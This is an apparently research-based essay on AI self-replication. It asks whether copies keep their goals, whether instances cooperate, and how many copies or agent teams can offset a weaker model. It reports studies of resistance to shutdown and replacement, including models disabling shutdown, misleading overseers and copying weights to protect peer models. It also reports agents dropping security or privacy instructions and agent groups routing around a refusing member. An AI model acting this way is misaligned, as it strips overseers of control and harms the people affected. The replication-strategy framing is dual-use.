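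Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better, but they can pick up drift from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and found that every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

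A new copy can start with or without the original's memory. If the original's goals have drifted, a copy that receives its full memory may drift too, while a copy of the same weights with no memory starts without that drift.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then told it to pursue low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet usually switched when it could reason before acting, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A copy that receives the original's whole memory along with a new job therefore may not do the new job.

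Drift can also depend on which value the instruction favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. In one test, the instruction was to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini broke this instruction more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed.

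This is partly reassuring for a family of copies. Goals that exist only in a prompt are the easiest to lose, but an instance that loses one may fall back on values in the weights, which all the copies share. But these values don't influence every model in the same way. In the same experiments, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up an instruction to protect privacy when comments argued that personal data would be more useful.

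### Do instances of one model cooperate?

If copies wanted the same outcome, they should do well in games that reward cooperation. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four instances of the same model play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player receives ten points and puts some of them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so player $i$, who contributes $C_i$, ends the round with

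$$10 - C_i + \frac{1.6}{4}\sum_j C_j$$

Each contributed point returns 0.4 points to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Players who care only about their own scores should therefore keep everything and end with ten points each, while players who care about the total should give everything and end with 16 each.

The opponents were exact copies in every game. In half of the games, the instances were told that they were playing against their own model, and in the other half they were told only that their opponents were AI agents, so any difference came from this information. When instructed to value the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 more points per round if it was told that it was playing against its own model. With instructions to be selfish, Claude showed no significant change, while Qwen3 contributed more and Llama 4 contributed less. Only 7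 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

Copies might also cooperate for another reason, even if each is selfish. If all four are sure to reason alike, each one in effect chooses between everyone giving, which yields 16 points, and everyone keeping, which yields ten. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests this idea by giving models a score for how similar their opponent is to them. Such scores can induce cooperation, but models differ drastically in how they respond. The data used to calculate the score made little or no difference. This is odd if the models were working out whether the opponent would make the same choice, because similarity on some kinds of question should be better evidence of that than similarity on others.

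Cassel and colleagues tested how five models treated other models in seven realistic settings, such as sharing a queue for computing time or managing another agent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own model family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok instances worse. To separate the effect of a model's name from that of the model itself, they switched the names in a resource-sharing task. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 percent of cases when it was labeled as Claude, but to another instance of Claude in only 15 percent when that instance was labeled as GPT.

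Claude's preference therefore depended on the name it saw, and hardly at all on how the other agent behaved. An impostor could exploit this, and two real copies that didn't recognize each other would gain nothing from having the same weights.

Models also protect each other from shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, eight models disabled shutdown processes, gave misleading answers or copied weights to save another model, without being told to. The rate reached 99 percent in some conditions and was higher for peers that had cooperated before. METR saw a similar "general inclination to help their peers" behind the Hugging Face incident, in which about 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack, according to Cassel and colleagues. But an inclination to help whoever has been helpful doesn't require shared goals, and it could lead a copy to side with an outsider against the original.

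### Groups that depart from their members' goals

Salib's second worry about copying applies even to goals that are not self-referential. Corporations and governments often do things the people in them don't want, and large groups of copies might do the same.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents that ran on the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a proposal for a client whose business aims conflicted with ethical limits, such as a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. The organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the client's aims better than the single agent did, but scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

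About a fifth of the gap arose because the single agent refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. An AI model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing which kind of system had written each one also found a gap. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model shows this gap.

The paper attributes the gap to how the organisations worked. Agents with a narrow part of the job overlooked ethical limits on the whole job, and agents with sound judgement failed to correct the others. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. This leaves the work to the agents most willing to do it. If a model refuses a job nine times in ten, and ten copies decide independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will agree. A group that works around refusals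 may then go ahead with a job that a single instance would usually turn down.

Groups of copies can also settle on a choice their members did not initially favour. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), populations of 24 instances of one model had to agree on a word through repeated interactions. Some populations converged on the word their instances had initially disfavoured. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT and Llama settled on "his", although individual instances of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

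*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) traces such effects to memory. Agents that seem unbiased in their first interaction build up different memories as they interact, and a shared bias develops from those memories. Choosing a word is very different from having a goal, but these experiments show that a population can move away from its members' starting preferences without any change to the weights.

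### Copies that are almost exact

A replicating system might also alter the file to save money. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two would shrink a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 gigabytes to about 14, so it could run on much cheaper hardware. But half a byte can take only 16 values, so compression has to round the weights, which changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If rounding raised the score of "yes" by 0.1 relative to "no", a model that had answered "yes" 70 percent of the time would do so about 72 percent of the time. Unlike training, rounding doesn't push the model towards any particular goal, so a large change in its goals seems unlikely. Over thousands of tokens, though, small shifts can lead to different actions, and a compressed copy lacks the guarantee that identical weights provide.

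Adapters, the small sets of added weights that save memory in fine-tuning, are riskier. In Hao and Ho's experiment, the adapter that taught models to identify with their weights also made them 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy. Nothing in the training dialogues had told them to resist. Giving each group of copies an adapter for its job, much as Amodei imagines, could therefore change the copies' goals by accident.

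Conversely, different weights can produce much the same character. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to support an "awakened" AI persona from Reddit, which was a long prompt about recursion and "becoming". With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve. The two models used this specification to produce 50 conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on them, so only text passed from the old weights to the new.

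The researchers then showed pairs of answers to the original persona and asked which answer was its own. When the new model also had the persona's prompt, the original chose correctly in 58 percent of 50 pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing. It chose correctly 52 percent of the time against a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on the same conversations.

Most of the resemblance seems to have come from the prompt. Without the prompt, the original could tell the new GPT-4o's answers from its own 98 percent of the time. When an unmodified GPT-4o had the prompt, the original mistook that model's answers for its own in 78 percent of pairs. Fifty pairs are too few to reveal small differences, and the test covers only how a persona talks, which may be a poor guide to what it would do with money or computing power. Still, the test shows that much of what makes a character recognisable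 can be in the context, which is not copied with the weight file.

In his post *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, Jeffrey Ladish expected advanced AI systems to face the problem of aligning their successors. One commenter replied that such systems could run more copies of themselves, much as a newly uploaded human brain could, and agreed with another commenter that copies would be easier to work with than large changes. A third warned that copies are "a lot more like separate beings" than one might think, because copying a model doesn't guarantee that the characters it produces will stay the same. This commenter thought running many copies could be dangerous if conversations between them didn't lead to agreement.

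Copying an AI's weights preserves whatever goals are in them more easily than training a new model does. However, the drift experiments support the warning that characters can change with their contexts.

### When copying does preserve goals

Some conditions for preserving goals are easy to meet. A system can confirm that a file arrived unaltered by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. It can start every copy with the same instructions and a clean memory, and restart copies before their contexts grow long. If instances rely on labels to identify each other, digital signatures would make the labels harder to fake. A group also needs a way for one member's objection to stop the others, which the organisations in Shen and colleagues' experiment lacked.

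Exact copies will work for the same outcome if their goal is about the world, or if the "I" in their goal refers to all of them. But a system probably can't tell which kind of goal it has by inspecting its weights because, as Salib points out, a learned goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form that is very hard to interpret.

The original AI could run a copy in a closed environment and give it a chance to gain at the original's expense. The original would learn more from this than from the same test of a newly trained model, because every other exact copy would be equally likely to take that chance in the same context. But a copy might recognise the test and behave differently once it was free to act.

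## How far can many independent attempts make up for a weaker model?

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task and let each one work alone. Most may fail, but one success is enough if it can be identified. This makes a weak model as good as a much stronger one on some tasks and adds nothing on others, depending mainly on how likely a single attempt is to succeed and whether the results can be checked.

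### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each copy solves the task with probability $p$. It fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ copies working independently all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is the coverage for this task, is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. When the chance per attempt, $p$, is small, a 95 percent chance of success takes about $3/p$ attempts, so a task that the model solves one time in a million takes about three million.

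Exact copies with the same prompt all have the same $p$, so their independent attempts differ only by chance. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt uses up only computation. A system can write a program 300 times and keep the version that works, but it can't open the same negotiation 300 times.

A language model gives every token some probability, so $p$ is rarely exactly zero, but it can be too small to matter in practice. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 108 trillion tokens that Qwen3's training compute could generate would allow about 11 billion attempts. That is enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success if $p$ is about three in ten billion. If each attempt took ten million tokens, as long agent tasks can, $p$ would have to be about three in ten million for the same compute to give the same chance.

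### Why the last tasks take most of the copies

On any one task, the chance that every copy fails shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows, but across a collection of tasks, the share left unsolved shrinks much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

Imagine a collection in which every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally common. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts at each is

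$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Nine attempts leave 10 percent of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1 percent, and 999 leave 0.1 percent. If every task had a $p$ of one half, nine attempts would leave only 0.2 percent. Progress on the mixed collection is slower because the copies soon finish the easy tasks. After $k$ attempts, most of the remaining tasks have a $p$ below about $1/k$, and the next $k$ attempts won't solve many of them.

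More generally, suppose the density of tasks near $p = 0$ is $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. The unsolved share is then close to $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$ for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is a power law, and a smaller $b$ means that more of the tasks are very hard. Cutting the failures tenfold takes ten times as many attempts if $b$ = 1, and a hundred times as many if $b$ = 1/2. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this density of tasks near $p = 0$. They tested the theory on 128 maths problems with a family of small models called Pythia. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law.

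If a share $z$ of the tasks have $p = 0$, coverage can never exceed $1 - z$, however many copies work on them. This limit is hard to determine in advance, because 10,000 failures in a row show only that $p$ is probably below three in 10,000. But $p$ depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model, so a better prompt might raise $p$ above zero for a task, while more copies would not.

The best-known measurements are in *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. If every bug had been equally hard, 13 attempts would have fixed about 90 percent of them. For most of the 44 percent still unfixed after 250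 attempts, the chance of success on each attempt must have been around 1 percent or less.

Smaller models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on a set of competitive programming problems. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on maths problems. Some of this gain was probably luck, because a model with 10,000 tries at a whole-number answer can guess it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection to coverage at large $k$ and proposes counting only the problems a model gets right in some minimum share of its attempts.

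None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, so thousands of copies of any of them would have done no better on these problems than a single copy. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

### Recognising a success

With a perfect verifier, all of this coverage turns into solved tasks. Software that checks mathematical proofs comes close to a perfect verifier. Some practical goals also have a built-in check, such as whether the new replica responded in Palisade's self-replication experiment.

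Most verifiers let some wrong answers through. Suppose an attempt is correct and passes the check with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability $q$. A system that keeps trying until something passes will end up with a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula. If $p$ is 1 percent and $q$ is 2 percent, the system will be right a third of the time whether it has a hundred copies or a million. A stronger model that is right 40 percent of the time on its first try would be more accurate than any number of these copies.

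Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in two sets of simple programming tasks. They used the tasks' ordinary tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger hidden set on the programs that passed. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited computation.

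Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens if a wrong program that passes the tests does some harm. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computation was free, and could be zero for a weak model. The model solves easy tasks early, so a task that is still unsolved after many attempts is probably hard for it, and the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. A replicating system might therefore gain more from improving its checks than from adding copies.

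Without a verifier, the copies can vote. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. If a hundred copies vote, the right answer beats the popular wrong one only about 10 percent of the time. With a thousand copies, it does so less than 0.01 percent of the time, because adding voters makes the most common answer more likely to win, even when it is wrong. With a verifier, ten of the same copies would find the right answer 97 percent of the time.

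Brown and colleagues measured the difference between producing a correct answer and selecting it, using maths problems. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They then selected answers by voting or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The share of problems answered correctly by the best of these methods rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, so the system would still have submitted a wrong answer to more than half of them.

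### Mistakes that every copy shares

Voting works well for people when their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel out. The errors of exact copies are about as far from independent as voters' errors can be. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) has language models vote on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99 percent of the people it represented, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one left the worst-served group of voters misrepresented about as often.

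*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much a correlated group is worth. If the correlation between two members' votes is $\gamma$, then $n$ members give a result about as stable as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. This can never exceed $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. At a correlation near one, as with Claude's five runs, any number of copies counts as about one.

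Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because their errors overlap. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both get a question wrong pick the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and more accurate models agree on their errors more often. A replicating system that added other companies' models to its vote would therefore still share many mistakes with them.

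Voting can reject a correct answer that some of the models found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. Including weaker models must explain part of the vote's poor result, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

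Agreement among copies also doesn't reliably show that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how consistently models repeat their answers to difficult science questions. On questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong, their average consistency was about 0.7 to 0.9. The sample was small, with only 46 questions in common. Still, a system that treated agreement among its copies as a sign of truth would often be most confident about the errors built into its weights.

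### Long tasks and checks along the way

Many tasks a replicating system might attempt take a long series of steps. If a task has 100 steps and a copy gets each one right 95 percent of the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. About 500 attempts then give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the system can check every step and repeat only the ones that went wrong, it finishes the task in an average of 100/0.95, or about 105, steps including repeats, compared with about 50,000 steps for 500 whole attempts run to the end.

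| Success rate per step | Whole 100-step attempts that succeed | Whole attempts for a 95% chance | Average step-attempts if each step can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | About 113,000 | 111 |
| 95% | 0.6% | About 500 | 105 |
| 99% | 37% | 7 | 101 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 2 | 100 |

Without checks, a small difference in reliability greatly changes how many attempts a model needs. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step needs seven attempts, while one that is right 90 percent of the time needs more than 100,000. With checks, this difference almost disappears. Real agents fall somewhere in between because they notice and repair some of their own mistakes.

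Agents solve more and longer tasks when they can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8 percent of a set of cyber-security tasks only with budgets of at least ten million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, meaning how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For the best models, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised this horizon about sevenfold, from about two hours to 14.

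However, most of these extra tokens went into longer attempts, in which the agent could see what had gone wrong and change course. A copy that starts afresh can't do this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in a persistent environment, such as repairing software. Copies are therefore a poorer substitute for long attempts on the practical work that would matter most to a replicating system.

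Feedback also made a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25.2 percentage points if it learned whether each answer was correct. Without feedback, the rise was 9.3 points, even counting a question as solved if any answer was right.

Larger token budgets improve results substantially on some tasks but very little on others. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.7 points on 12 research-level maths problems when they raised the budget from one to ten million tokens. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a set of software repairs gained only 0.3 points. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that train other models. On harder tasks, the agents used additional tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task required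 a different one.

Fresh copies can still become the better use of tokens eventually. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied tasks that give each solution a score, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. To compare budgets, they used Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to turn results between players into a scale of strength. The benefit of independent attempts follows from a simple argument. If one group makes $n$ attempts and another makes $m$, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the first group wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. On the Elo scale, this is an advantage of

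$$400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

If no two attempts tie, ten times as many attempts therefore gain 400 points on any task. The four agents that Liu and colleagues tested often did better than this at first, by building on their earlier work. Later in their sessions, which ran to as many as 100 million tokens, they gained less than they would have by starting again. On one packing puzzle, three separate sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones with the same total budget. The strongest human programmers, by contrast, went on for days improving faster than independent attempts would have.

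A steady gain of 400 points for each tenfold increase in copies can come with little improvement in the solutions, because the rating records which solution is better but not by how much. A thousand copies will beat a hundred 91 percent of the time even if their best solutions are almost equally bad. On pass-or-fail tasks with $p = 0$, every attempt ties, so extra copies add no points.

### Does training add anything that more attempts would not?

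Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, making it more likely to produce those that a verifier accepts. If this only made the model succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally, running more copies and checking their answers with the verifier could produce the same successes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that this was largely true of the methods they tested. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version. In another experiment,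 training raised single-attempt success from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

By this account, training a model once saves the extra attempts that copies would otherwise need on every task. Raising $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1 to 30 percent cuts the attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success from about 300 to nine. By contrast, a model distilled from the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than it had before that training at every number of attempts.

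Critics questioned whether the coverage figures reflected correct reasoning or lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirmed that untrained models catch up if only the final answer counts, but found that the trained model usually does better if the reasoning must also be correct. It showed no improvement on one of the five maths tests. Lucky guesses can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues found that untrained models also catch up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. They also read the untrained model's answers to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

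Later work suggests that training can add and remove abilities at the same time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the model rarely solves, where training may settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some but lost the ability to solve others. Coverage rose above the untrained model's when training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts.

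This seems to conflict with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which points out that a problem with no successful attempt gives ordinary reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce. But eight failures don't show that $p$ is zero. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 85 percent of the time. If $p$ is zero, however, a system that learns only from its own successes faces the same obstacle as one that only makes copies.

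The strongest evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from experiments on agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could use its tools in each attempt. The trained agent's lead over the untrained one grew with more attempts, whereas in the maths experiments it had disappeared.

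This result is less surprising when we consider long tasks. At 80 percent reliability per step, an attempt at a 100-step task succeeds about twice in ten billion tries. If training raises the reliability to 95 percent, without teaching the model any new kind of step, about 500 copies would probably produce at least one success. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore let a model complete long tasks that no affordable number of copies of the weaker model could.

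### What a better model is worth in copies

If a stronger model solves a task with probability $p_s$ and a weaker one with probability $p_w$, the number of weak attempts that match one strong attempt is

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-p_s)}{\ln(1-p_w)}$$

For a strong model that succeeds half the time, this is about 14 attempts at $p_w$ = 5 percent, 69 at 1 percent and 6,900 at 0.01 percent. No single ratio of weak-model to strong-model attempts holds for every task, but Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves had similar shapes within a family of models, so a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage.

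Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far more search can make up for less training compute. He trained about 200 small networks to play the board game Hex, then varied how many possible continuations each one searched before a move. A network with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The odds are the same when one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that more compute might similarly give a player more strategies to choose from, though he said the match could be a coincidence.

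Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) reached a similar figure for a wider range of methods. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, summarises their finding as a trade-off in which using a tenth of the training compute requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. In his own comparison of more recent language models on a test of graduate-level science, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. He calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, which is closer to 1.2. The comparison is also rough because the groups of models may differ in other ways, such as their developers' methods.

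These results suggest that a system with many copies could make up for a tenfold gap in training compute. At 15 to one, 15,000 instances would do the work of 1,000 instances of a model with ten times the training compute. The difference in compute needed to run them could be less than 15-fold, since a model with less training is often smaller and uses less compute per token. If the ratio held for two more tenfold steps, matching one instance of a model with a thousand times the training compute would take about 3,400 instances.

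There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. Epoch AI notes that inference compute can be traded for training compute only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every budget. The trade-off also depends on how hard the problem is. Snell and colleagues (2024), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that the best way to spend inference compute varies with the problem. When Ruiloba Portilla compared two models released together, the larger one gained about five times as much per extra token on a hard test of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on an easier test.

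The figures are also optimistic for copying because they come from Jones's networks searching more deeply and the language models reasoning for longer. Separate copies can match those gains only if independent attempts work as well as one continuous attempt and something can pick out the best result.

In simulated cyber-attacks, using a better model can help much more than adding computation. AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token budget from ten million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent. With ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even if every tenfold increase in tokens multiplied GPT-4o's progress by 1.59, it would have needed about 6,000 times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6.

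For some tasks, no number of independent attempts can make up for a weaker model. METR (2026) points out that the spending a model needs to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. A replicating system whose model can't reach it would have to give its copies better tools, let them build on each other's results, or find a different model.

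## What do copies gain by working together?

Copies that divide up the work can finish jobs too long for any one of them. They can also write down what they learn, so later copies start with better information even though the weights stay the same. But a group usually uses more computation than a single copy, and much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from that extra computation.

### How copies divide a task

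Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context, which can hold only 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, each of which searches for part of the answer in a separate context and sends back a summary. The lead agent combines the summaries, starts more subagents if something is missing, and passes the result to another agent that adds citations.

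The lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task, according to advice from Anthropic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and the subagents distracted each other with updates.

A group can also work without a leader. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one large program together. Each instance claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two chose the same task, the software that tracked file changes made the second pick another. After finishing a task, an instance merged the others' changes into its own version and uploaded the result. A new instance then started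 with an empty context and read the project's notes to find out what to do next.

Separate contexts save computation as well as time. Most language models compare each new token with every earlier token in the context. If a job has $m$ parts of $L$ tokens each, one context for the whole job takes about $(mL)^2/2$ comparisons, while separate contexts take about $mL^2/2$ in total, which is $m$ times fewer. Epoch AI adds that one long context wastes memory, because the model is still storing data about the first four parts of a job when it works on the fifth.

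However, one instance can get the same savings if it writes down the result of each part and clears its context before starting the next. Only the saving in time requires several copies to run at once. A fair test of teamwork would therefore give the group and the single instance the same total budget, and let the single instance take notes.

### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025). It tested nine models on six kinds of task, with each model working alone and in four types of team. In the simplest type, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without checking them. In the others, the agents reported to a lead agent, debated each other, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with teams of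 up to four agents.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best type of team | Change with the worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

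The best teams raised success in financial analysis from the single agent's 34.9 percent to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent. Across all the tasks and types of team, the average relative change was −0.3 percent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. The teams assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. They therefore used tokens on messages about a job that needed only one agent.

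Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is quite uncertain, because they calculate it from two estimated effects, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their own results also include exceptions. Teams that debated did better than a single agent at office work, even though the single agent's success rate was already well above the threshold. At command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below it, teams with a leader did much worse.

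The same paper reports that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a leader. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, rather than how many more tasks fail. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

The teams may also have used more computation than the single agents. Kim and colleagues gave both the same maximum number of reasoning rounds, but they report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. Some of the teams' gain in financial analysis could therefore come from extra computation. Extra computation can't explain their losses on other tasks, so the evidence that splitting a task can hurt performance is stronger than the evidence that it can help.

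Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the number of tokens more directly. They used questions that require several facts in a chain, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. A single agent received a whole budget of reasoning tokens, while five kinds of team divided the same budget among their members. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent, agents that debated averaged 38.0 percent, and agents that took separate parts of the question averaged 34.2 percent. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

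They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ a message that another agent writes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can leave out something that matters, but it can't reveal more about the answer than the full text did. The best possible reader of the full text therefore does at least as well as the best possible reader of the summary.

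Real models don't read perfectly, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. A model may overlook a fact in a long or cluttered context that it would notice in a short summary. The theorem also doesn't cover copies that each find documents the single agent never had time to open. It is therefore a much stronger argument against dividing a short reasoning problem among copies than against dividing a search through thousands of pages.

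Developers have learned similar lessons from experience. In January 2026, Cara Phillips and colleagues at Anthropic published a guide to multi-agent systems. Its main message, according to the blog gu-log (2026), is that most people don't need such a system. The guide describes teams at Anthropic that spent months building multi-agent systems, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*).

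### What large groups have built

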